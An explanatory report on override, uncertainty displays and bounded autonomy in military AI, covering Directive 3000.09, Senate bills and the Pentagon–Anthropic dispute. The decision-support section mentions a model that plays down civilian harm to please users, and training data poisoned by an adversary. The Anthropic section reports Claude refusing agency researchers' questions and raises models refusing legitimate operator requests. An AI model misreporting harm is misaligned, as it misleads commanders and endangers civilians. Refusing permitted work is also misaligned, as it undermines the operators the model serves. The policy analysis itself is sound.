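# Override, uncertainty displays and limits on autonomy in military AI: what is required and what works under stress

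## What the three features are and what each needs in order to work

Armed forces use software to sort sensor data, pick out possible targets and propose ways to attack them. A wrong output can kill civilians or a force's own troops, so laws, military directives and engineering standards call for three safeguards: a person should be able to override the software, the software should show how uncertain its outputs are, and it should act only within limits people have set. These features are fairly easy to write into a contract, but whether they work depends on conditions outside the software, above all how many seconds a busy person has and what other information that person can check.

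Most of the software in question is a decision-support system, which gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not itself apply force. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, compares these systems to navigation apps, which gather traffic data and propose a route that the driver may ignore. Some military systems help to plan strikes over weeks or months, while others serve air-defence crews who have seconds to decide.

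Older systems follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always gives the same answer. Newer ones use machine learning, in which the software builds a model from labelled examples. It identifies an object as a missile by how closely it resembles the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. This helps with problems that nobody can reduce to rules, but it also makes outputs harder to explain and errors harder to predict.

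An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish it from a decision-support system by the role of the user, who can accept, revise or reject what a decision-support system offers. The two kinds of system share components, though. Holland Michel points out that a target-recognition tool that advises a person could do the same job inside an autonomous weapon, which is why the record of automated weapons is relevant to advisory software too.

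### From sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a large vehicle parked beside a road. Software detects the object and classifies it as an armoured fighting vehicle, and an analyst can look at the video and intervene at once. The next step is to identify whose vehicle it is. The software may combine the video with intercepted radio signals and earlier sightings, and conclude that this is an enemy tank. The analyst can correct the label or ask for another pass with a different sensor.

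The software then ranks the tank among other candidate targets by the threat it poses or the value of destroying it. A staff officer can reorder the list or remove the tank from it. For targets near the top, the software matches weapons to the target, estimates the damage to the surroundings and offers one or more courses of action, which are plans that set out which forces do what, when and where. A planner can change the weapon or the hour. Finally, the commander approves, alters or refuses the plan, and an approved order goes to the unit that fires. A person can still call off the strike after launch if the weapon accepts an abort command.

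None of the software's steps determines whether the attack is lawful. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports that Neil Davison of the ICRC said at a summit panel that detecting the shape of a tank does not establish whether anyone may attack it at that moment, with those civilians nearby. Detection provides a technical proxy for part of that judgment.

On the same panel, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales divided the process into building a picture of the situation and suggesting actions. Several people might still catch an error in the picture, but far fewer have the chance to catch an error in a suggested action. In the ICRC's examples, one output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while another predicts with 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, adds that it poses a threat, and recommends long-range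 artillery. A commander who receives only the second output makes one decision, whether to trust the system, in place of the several separate judgments that staff officers used to make. The ICRC calls the danger in this arrangement the "rubber stamp". Holland Michel expects more of these judgments to be merged because it saves time. By some estimates, target searches and analyses that took hours could take minutes, and those that took minutes could take seconds.

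### What an override needs

An override is a person's ability to reject, stop or reverse what a system recommends or does, in time to change the outcome. The timing matters most. What an override requires also depends on what happens if the person does nothing. An autonomous weapon carries on unless somebody stops it. With a purely advisory system, no weapon fires until somebody acts on the advice, so an override can be as simple as withholding a signature.

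In either case, the person must first notice that something is wrong. To confirm the suspicion, they need another source of information, so the ICRC recommends designs that let users cross-check an output. A second screen fed by the same faulty radar would not help. The person also needs time and a control that takes effect. An abort button does not provide an override if the missile's receiver is jammed and cannot pick up the command.

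An override also needs an operator willing to use it. Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive not to, because superiors will blame an operator whose override goes wrong, whereas an operator who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine.

The time requirement can be calculated. Suppose the commander in the example approved the strike and the missile needs 45 seconds to reach the tank. A bus pulls up beside the tank at the moment of launch. The missile will accept an abort command. All the figures below are invented.

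| Step | One strike under way | Three strikes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the bus on the video | 12 s | 22 s |
| Understand that it is within the blast area | 14 s | 20 s |
| Decide to abort | 8 s | 8 s |
| Transmit the command and divert the missile | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Total** | **39 s** | **55 s** |
| Time to impact | 45 s | 45 s |
| Outcome | 6 s to spare | 10 s too late |

The missile, button and operator are the same in both columns, but the override fails when the operator is busy. A demonstration with one strike and a rested operator would not have revealed this problem. Making the radio link instantaneous would save five seconds, but the busy operator would still be five seconds late. An alarm that cut the time to notice the bus from 22 seconds to 10 would bring the total down to 43 seconds, just inside the limit.

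Some weapons give people no chance to intervene. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) imagines an air-to-air missile that finds its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on such weapons in 2023, thinks human judgment enters at the decision to launch. With such a missile, people have to do all the noticing, understanding and deciding before then.

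Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and this scarcity is inherent because no change in procedure can lengthen the flight. Induced scarcity arises when commanders press their staff to keep up with the machine's output, and commanders can relieve it by easing that pressure. Fast software does not necessarily help with either kind, because someone has to check its output, and for a decision as grave as a nuclear response, checking may take all the time the software saved.

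Operational stress includes time pressure, workload, fatigue, danger, poor data and enemy interference. These tend to occur together. An attack raises the workload just as jamming degrades the data, and it frightens the people who have to deal with both.

### What an uncertainty display needs

An uncertainty display is any part of an interface that shows the user how likely the system's output is to be wrong, or what information the system lacks. It may be a percentage beside a label, a shaded area around a position on a map, or a warning that conditions have changed. Pavlin told the summit panel that developers were trying to build in warnings of this last kind, for when the system can detect that it may have become less reliable.

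A percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 80% should be right 80% of the time. If a calibrated system marks a hundred vehicles as enemy tanks with 85% confidence, about 85 are enemy tanks and about 15 are something else, but the commander cannot tell from the percentage which 15. Amoroso and colleagues make the same point about accuracy in general, arguing that good statistics over many cases do not allow anyone to predict how a machine-learning system will behave in the next one.

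Engineers measure calibration on test data, and it holds in the field only as long as conditions there resemble the test. In war, the enemy deliberately changes those conditions with decoys, camouflage and unusual behaviour, and the ICRC warns that such deception can quickly make training data obsolete. The display might still show 85% confidence when the system was right only 60% of the time.

Even an accurate confidence figure is useful only if the user has time to act on it and some idea of what to do differently at 60% than at 90%. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher in military human-machine teaming on the same panel, contrasted two designs. One shows the user the action that the algorithm scores highest. The other shows several actions with the arguments for and against each, which encourages the user to read more critically. He added that too much explanation is counterproductive,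 because the user cannot consider it all in the time available.

Designers hope that uncertainty displays will counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. A crew may fire at a friendly aircraft because the screen shows it as hostile, or overlook a hostile one because the screen shows nothing. A confidence figure might prompt a second look in the first case, but it cannot help in the second because there is no output to attach it to.

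### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public debate usually describes the human role with two phrases. A person is "in the loop" if the system needs informed human approval for each action, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Some writers add "out of the loop" for weapons that nobody can recall. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles an area and dives into any radar that fits its criteria.

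The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are too broad. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, describe the operator of the French Crotale NG air-defence missile as on the loop, but only in the form of a time-restricted veto, and they list the system's response time as six seconds. A supervisor with an hour to decide would also be on the loop. The label can also change with policy and procedure while the hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop.

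Horowitz would drop the "loop" vocabulary. He objects that it suggests continuous supervision of each weapon, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have, and that it confuses the operator who fires with the commander who authorised the mission. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard it does not define precisely. It does not contain the words "human in the loop".

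His criticism of the phrases is sound, but the replacement is also incomplete, because a responsible commander can authorise an attack without anyone being in a position to catch a mistake. The loop phrases are even less informative for decision-support systems, which have a person in the loop by design. Klaudia Klonowska, another member of the 2023 panel, named a more informative factor, which is whether the user has one, three or five hours to decide.

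### Bounded autonomy, and two guns that show it

When a person could not realistically decide in the time available, designers can move human judgment to an earlier point. Bounded autonomy lets a system act only within limits set by people, such as target type, area, duration, number of engagements or task. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists three widely discussed ways of controlling autonomous weapons: control over the weapon's parameters, control over the environment of use, and human-machine interaction during use. Bounds fall mainly under the first two. For a decision-support system, a bound might allow the software to rank targets in a named district but not to propose weapons against them.

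Ship-defence guns are the simplest working example. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that fires at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. Watts and Bode describe its automatic cycle. The search radar picks up an incoming object at about 10 miles, and the software starts a track and assigns a priority. At 5 miles the fire-control radar locks on. At about 2 miles the gun opens fire and continues until it has dealt with the threat, then turns to the next one or stops. The Dutch-built Goalkeeper works the same way, with a 30-millimetre gun that fires 4,200 rounds a minute. It responds in five to six seconds, whereas in the invented budget above, even the operator with a single strike to watch needed twelve seconds to notice the bus.

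People therefore make their decisions beforehand. Operators set minimum and maximum values for features such as angle of approach and speed, and the gun engages only targets within those limits. Horowitz explains that operators also choose the mode, normally controlling Phalanx directly and switching it to automatic when more threats arrive than a human can track. They can still override it manually, but this may help little when impact is seconds away.

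The limits work only if the features they measure distinguish threats from friendly aircraft. If a friendly aircraft approaches at an angle and speed that fit the same profile as an enemy missile, the gun will fire at it. This would be an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. Such engagements can also happen under direct human control. In 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri locked onto an American A-6E aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing, and shot it down. The review board found that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered fire too early, while the aircraft was still inside the engagement zone.

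Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that all machine autonomy is bounded, so guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper are the normal case. He starts from two official definitions. The American one, in Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it. Phalanx and Goalkeeper qualify, although their designers in the 1970s used no artificial intelligence. NATO defines autonomy in general, as the ability to function "within parameters established by programming and without outside intervention", in pursuit of desired goals and on the basis of acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation. That sounds more demanding, and the guns meet it only on a generous reading of "knowledge" and "awareness". Both definitions still limit autonomy, since the American one requires somebody to activate the weapon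 and NATO's does not let the system choose its own parameters.

Schraagen then considers a stricter account by the engineer David Kaber, for whom an autonomous agent must be able to survive in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. No present weapon does all three, and Schraagen doubts that commanders would accept one that did, since they could not predict what it would do. To get around this problem, he draws on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people reason sensibly but only within simplified models of the world. On this view, machines also act autonomously within simplified models. "Platform autonomy" is what the weapon does by itself after activation. "Mission autonomy" is Schraagen's somewhat confusing name for the human decisions about what the weapon should do and under which constraints. Software may help to draft a plan, but a commander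 adjusts or approves it before it passes to the machine.

The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation hardly shows that no control is required afterwards. Schraagen grants the point but replies that many systems are also supervised after activation, and that if a weapon's behaviour departs from its constraints, testing should have exposed the fault. His reply depends on testers being able to foresee the conditions of war, which he doubts elsewhere in the chapter. His argument does establish that every weapon has limits, but not whether a given limit, such as "any radar in this area", is tight enough.

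Limits can also become unclear during a mission. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The person who set the limit had a formation in mind, so the limit doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one.

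A system in that position needs a fail-safe state, the condition it enters by default when it fails, loses contact or reaches a limit. An obvious choice for the swarm is to break off the attack. Choosing a fail-safe state for a ship's gun is harder, because a gun that stops firing when the target's identity is uncertain would spare a friendly aircraft but also let a missile through.

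## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and the 2026 efforts to rewrite it

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and was "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive sets conditions for design, testing and training, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons. A deputy secretary of defense signed it, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. In 2026 the White House ordered an update, and a Senate committee drafted a law that covers many of the same subjects.

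### What the 2023 text requires of designers

The directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The wording is deliberately vague. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US Mission to the United Nations that the appropriate level depends on the weapon's environment. Because a weapon cannot be tested against the general standard alone, engineers have to work from the directive's narrower clauses.

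Three of these concern the interface. It must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform by itself. A crew whose gun can switch between manual and automatic fire needs this information, because someone who believes the gun is in manual mode will not be watching for mistakes in automatic fire. The clause assumes that operators have been trained, and elsewhere the directive requires the armed services to certify that they have.

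The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status". The directive does not list what counts as status, but the term most naturally covers things like the current mode, a faulty sensor or a lost radio link. It does not obviously cover whether the system has identified a target correctly. A system whose components all work can still label a bus as a tank, and a status panel would show no fault.

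The remaining interface clause calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. It is the closest the design clauses come to requiring an override, but it sets no time limit. The glossary provides a rough time standard. In AGORA's archived copy of the directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, it defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether they can do so depends on the operators as much as on the controls, as the invented bus example showed. A weapon could satisfy all three interface clauses and still fall short of the glossary's definition whenever its operator was busy.

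Another clause combines bounded autonomy with a fail-safe state. Weapons must complete engagements within a timeframe, area and other relevant constraints that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. The directive gives no figures, so one commander might allow a drone ten minutes over a single valley and another might allow six hours over a province. Designers also have to choose between the two defaults. A drone can obtain operator input only while its radio link works, so if enemy jamming cuts the link, it can only end the engagement.

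Breaking off an engagement also carries risks, as the example of the ship's gun showed, and the directive allows for this. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It rejects achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". It doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

The directive calls for evidence from realistic tests as well as a sound design. Testing, training and doctrine together must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. When engineers change the software after the initial operational tests, testers must check that critical safety features have not degraded. For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. The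 directive refers designers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's engineering standard for managing hazards, for system safety. The directive doesn't specify what workload test crews should face, or what proportion of crews should manage to stop a bad engagement in time.

The directive also applies five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last principle bears most directly on overrides. It calls for AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This could mean an operator aborting an attack within seconds or an engineer withdrawing a faulty program a week later, which would prevent further errors but not help the people harmed by the first.

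No clause of the directive requires an uncertainty display. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel", but those personnel may be investigators or engineers who examine the system long after the weapon was fired. It also requires training on a system's capabilities and limitations, which could teach a crew that a classifier performs badly in dust, but not that its current output is doubtful. A designer could therefore comply with every interface clause and show the operator only the word "hostile". Because the directive doesn't require systems to show confidence, it doesn't require that confidence to be calibrated either. One possible reason is the range of weapons it covers, from rule-based guns that calculate no probability of error to classifiers that score every object they detect. That would explain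 why there is no universal rule, but a rule could still apply to the systems that produce scores.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Besides its design clauses, the directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

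At the first review, officials check that the design includes the capabilities people will need to exercise judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the developers have a testing plan. At the second, the capabilities, interface, doctrine and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow such judgment. Officials must also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its environment, data and use. A weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets, missions, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

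Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed platforms against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they fire only at materiel, not people. Phalanx fits that description. The same exemption extends to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and another covers the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

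A great deal therefore depends on the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. By definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if the software could select its own. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval, but the weapon may have no technical means of enforcing that limit.

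The glossary does narrow one part of the definition, the "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. In Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation, a swarm free to attack any tank of the same model would therefore count as autonomous and need senior review.

### Software outside the weapon

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which excludes most decision-support software. In the earlier example of the vehicle beside the road, if the software that identifies and ranks the vehicle is part of an armed drone, the directive covers it, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise the ones selected. If the same software runs on a computer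 at headquarters and sends its list to a staff officer, the clauses on interfaces and on time and area do not apply, even though the software could make the same error. Some borderline cases are open to argument because the directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call this a critical gap. They think policymakers have neglected decision support software because they assume it leaves human judgment intact, when it actually shapes the decision before the human sees it. In their example, a system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of collateral damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, using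 only the aircraft already nearby. The software offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate, and the officers have to weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

That decision depends entirely on the estimate, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways it could be wrong. An enemy might have corrupted the training data or fed the system false sensor readings. Developers might have rewarded the software for the wrong thing, so that it favours low-value targets that are easy to confirm. A model might also learn to please its users and play down civilian harm when a higher figure would hinder the mission. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced AI models, which makes them plausible in military use but doesn't show how often they would occur there.

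The memo proposes four additions to the directive for software that generates targets or recommends lethal force:

- The chain of command would name one person as accountable for each engagement.
- Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
- The system would keep logs and a readable record of the reasoning that the model wrote out on the way to its answer.
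- Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", the legal category that covers weapons.

Outside the directive, the memo calls for more testing under time pressure, purchasing standards for reliability, and training on the failures it describes.

The second proposal bears most directly on overrides, but it could require many analysts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that software proposes 100 targets a day, each target passes through four stages, and a proper review takes five minutes per stage. The reviews would take about 33 hours a day, or five analysts on eight-hour shifts. At 1,000 targets a day, they would take 42 analysts. A rule that required careful review without limiting the number of targets per analyst could easily lead analysts to approve targets without properly checking them, which the rule was meant to prevent. The memo's example also shows confidence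 levels on the screen, but none of its recommendations requires anyone to check that those levels are calibrated.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that an autonomous weapon now includes the "kill chain" as well as the drone or missile that delivers force. The kill chain is the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. CSIS would treat that software as a weapon system in its own right and change regulation and training to match.

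Under the present directive, this change would remove the exclusion for systems that are not weapons, and the rules on interfaces, testing and operator training would then apply. Senior review might still not be required, because the system would count as semi-autonomous, and so be exempt, as long as an operator selected each target from the software's list. To close that gap, the Pentagon would have to change the exemption as well as the definition, or add separate rules for decision-support software as IAPS proposes.

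The opposing case is that existing rules already govern the decision, whichever software informs it. The law of war and the rules of engagement bind a commander who acts on a machine's advice just as they bind one who acts on an analyst's. A Pentagon official made a related point in June 2026, saying that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The ethical principles also refer to the department's AI capabilities in general, not only to weapons. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that Congress added to these rules in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses.

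This answers the charge that no law governs decision-support software. It is less convincing as an answer to IAPS, which worries that the person in charge may have no practical way to catch an error. The ethical principles contain nothing as specific as even the directive's modest interface clauses.

Another objection is that reviews take time, and delay can also kill. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to defences against drones in a memo of 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The argument is strong for a base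 that already faces drone attacks, and the directive partly allows for it by letting defensive weapons of this kind skip senior review if operators supervise them. The argument is weaker for a program that headquarters staff will use for years, because a delay of a few months for testing matters little given how many decisions the program will influence.

### A new targeting doctrine and a dispute over who can switch AI off

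In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, which lays out how US forces decide what to fire at, but did not announce it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported on it in June, in an article NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future says that currently "a human initiates actions" and foresees a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

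Under the change, a strike that now lapses if a busy officer does nothing would go ahead unless the officer stepped in. Directive 3000.09 would cover this arrangement if the action were an attack by a weapon, and would require senior review unless a defensive exemption applied. Software outside any weapon could redirect a drone's camera or add a building to a target list under the same arrangement without being subject to the directive.

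The chapter is a forecast. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision resulted from a multi-year process of exercises, wargames and assessments. The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The drafters acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they supply none. They also expanded the guidance on reducing civilian harm. The approval came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

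While revising the doctrine, the Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company's reason for the second refusal was that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in such weapons. Hegseth and President Donald Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives. On 3 March, after talks failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from defence contracts.

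Anthropic was trying to limit autonomy from outside the chain of command. It could do this through its contract and also by training Claude to refuse certain requests. An operator who meets such a refusal mid-operation may have no way to override it. The directive does not address limits set by a supplier. It requires protection against interference by "unauthorized parties", but a supplier enforcing its contract is not obviously one.

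Trump addressed the matter on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, instructs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

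This clause protects the user's control of the system from interference by the supplier. It doesn't help an operator reject a bad recommendation, and it could slow an urgent repair if the supplier had to wait for approval before changing a faulty model. The text is also unclear about whether a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests before delivery is preventing its use. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Like the directive's clause on deactivation, this definition sets no time limit.

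The courts have since divided over the designation. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the part based on one of the two laws and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the part based on the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

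The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence: Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. Neither was a failure in combat. The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and did not require a hostile motive on the company's part. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

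Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it should not, while the department feared that one would fail to act when it should. Both fears can be justified for the same model, since software may misidentify targets and also refuse legitimate requests. The ruling settled, for now, who may exclude whom from a contract. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

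### The overdue update

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update must keep pace with AI's capabilities and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support software. Just Security urged the department to use the update to clarify where AI agents belong, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks in several steps. The company Scale AI promotes such agents for "agentic warfare", in which they would act as teammates and propose courses of action to commanders. Rules for this software might also come from a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which the memorandum ordered within the same 90 days.

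The revised directive was due on 3 September 2026. That week *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the new text as still to come. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. An unpublished revision is possible, because the department said little publicly about its new targeting doctrine, but the 2023 directive was a public document.

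Work on fielding autonomous systems has meanwhile continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for a new four-star command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October.

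### The Senate committee's text

Congress could settle some of these matters by law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee also wanted commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and it listed what systems must provide to support this.

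| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same phrase, plus ultimate human responsibility |
| Supervision | Optional: an unsupervised weapon can pass senior review | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Intervention | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions; power to end an engagement in operator-supervised weapons | Methods for intervention or termination |
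| Fail-safe | The weapon ends the engagement or asks the operator if it cannot keep within its time, area and other limits | Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control |
| Monitoring | Transparent feedback on system status | Adequate monitoring data for controllers |
| Records | Auditable technologies and data sources | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Incidents | Monitoring and data collection after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
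| Review | Senior review, with exemptions and a waiver | The existing review process becomes law |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific clause | No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate |

The lines on supervision and intervention would change the most. The directive permits an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall after launch if senior officials approve it. If the Senate's wording applies to every autonomous weapon, it would be hard to reconcile with the air-to-air missile that Horowitz imagined. The Pentagon might reply, in line with Horowitz's argument, that a commander supervises such a missile by deciding to launch it. If that reading prevailed, the new requirement would add little to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

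The directive is arguably stronger on fail-safe states. Manual control is useful only if the operator has a working link and enough time, and a weapon often needs its fail-safe because one of these is missing. The directive's instruction to end the engagement works without a link. A combined rule could require manual control when people can use it and a safe default otherwise.

The requirement to record the data and logic behind target selection goes further than the directive's general call for auditable technology. It would let an investigator reconstruct the data the software used to select a target. For a machine-learning system, though, the inputs are much easier to record than the logic, because the model's calculations do not take the form of reasons that a person could read. The repository would also preserve records of near misses. When an operator stops a bad engagement in time,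 there is no wreckage to investigate, so without these records the Pentagon could not tell how often its overrides succeed, or how narrowly.

The closest item to an uncertainty display on the Arms Control Association's list is monitoring data, and no item calls for confidence figures or calibration. The bill may do more for decision-support software. It would require a Pentagon review process for "AI capabilities" as well as for autonomous weapons, according to a committee summary reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The scope of that review depends on how the final law defines "AI capabilities".

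Most of the committee's language comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Several rival bills take different approaches to definitions and testing. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive uses "select and engage". Because of the "or", the bill's definition, read literally, would cover a weapon that only identifies targets by itself and leaves the rest to the operator. The directive treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous. The bill's definition would still not cover software that is not part of a weapon.

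In the House, Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) appears broader because its stated purpose covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems". But the heading of its main section refers to AI-enabled *weapon* systems, so it is unclear whether the bill covers decision support. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would forbid using AI to target nuclear weapons, a ban that the committee left out.

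Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), deals more directly with whether these features work. It would require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to publish standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". Such a benchmark could require a crew to catch a given share of the system's errors within a set time, which would test an override more fully than inspecting the interface can. The committee adopted substantial portions of Kelly's bill.

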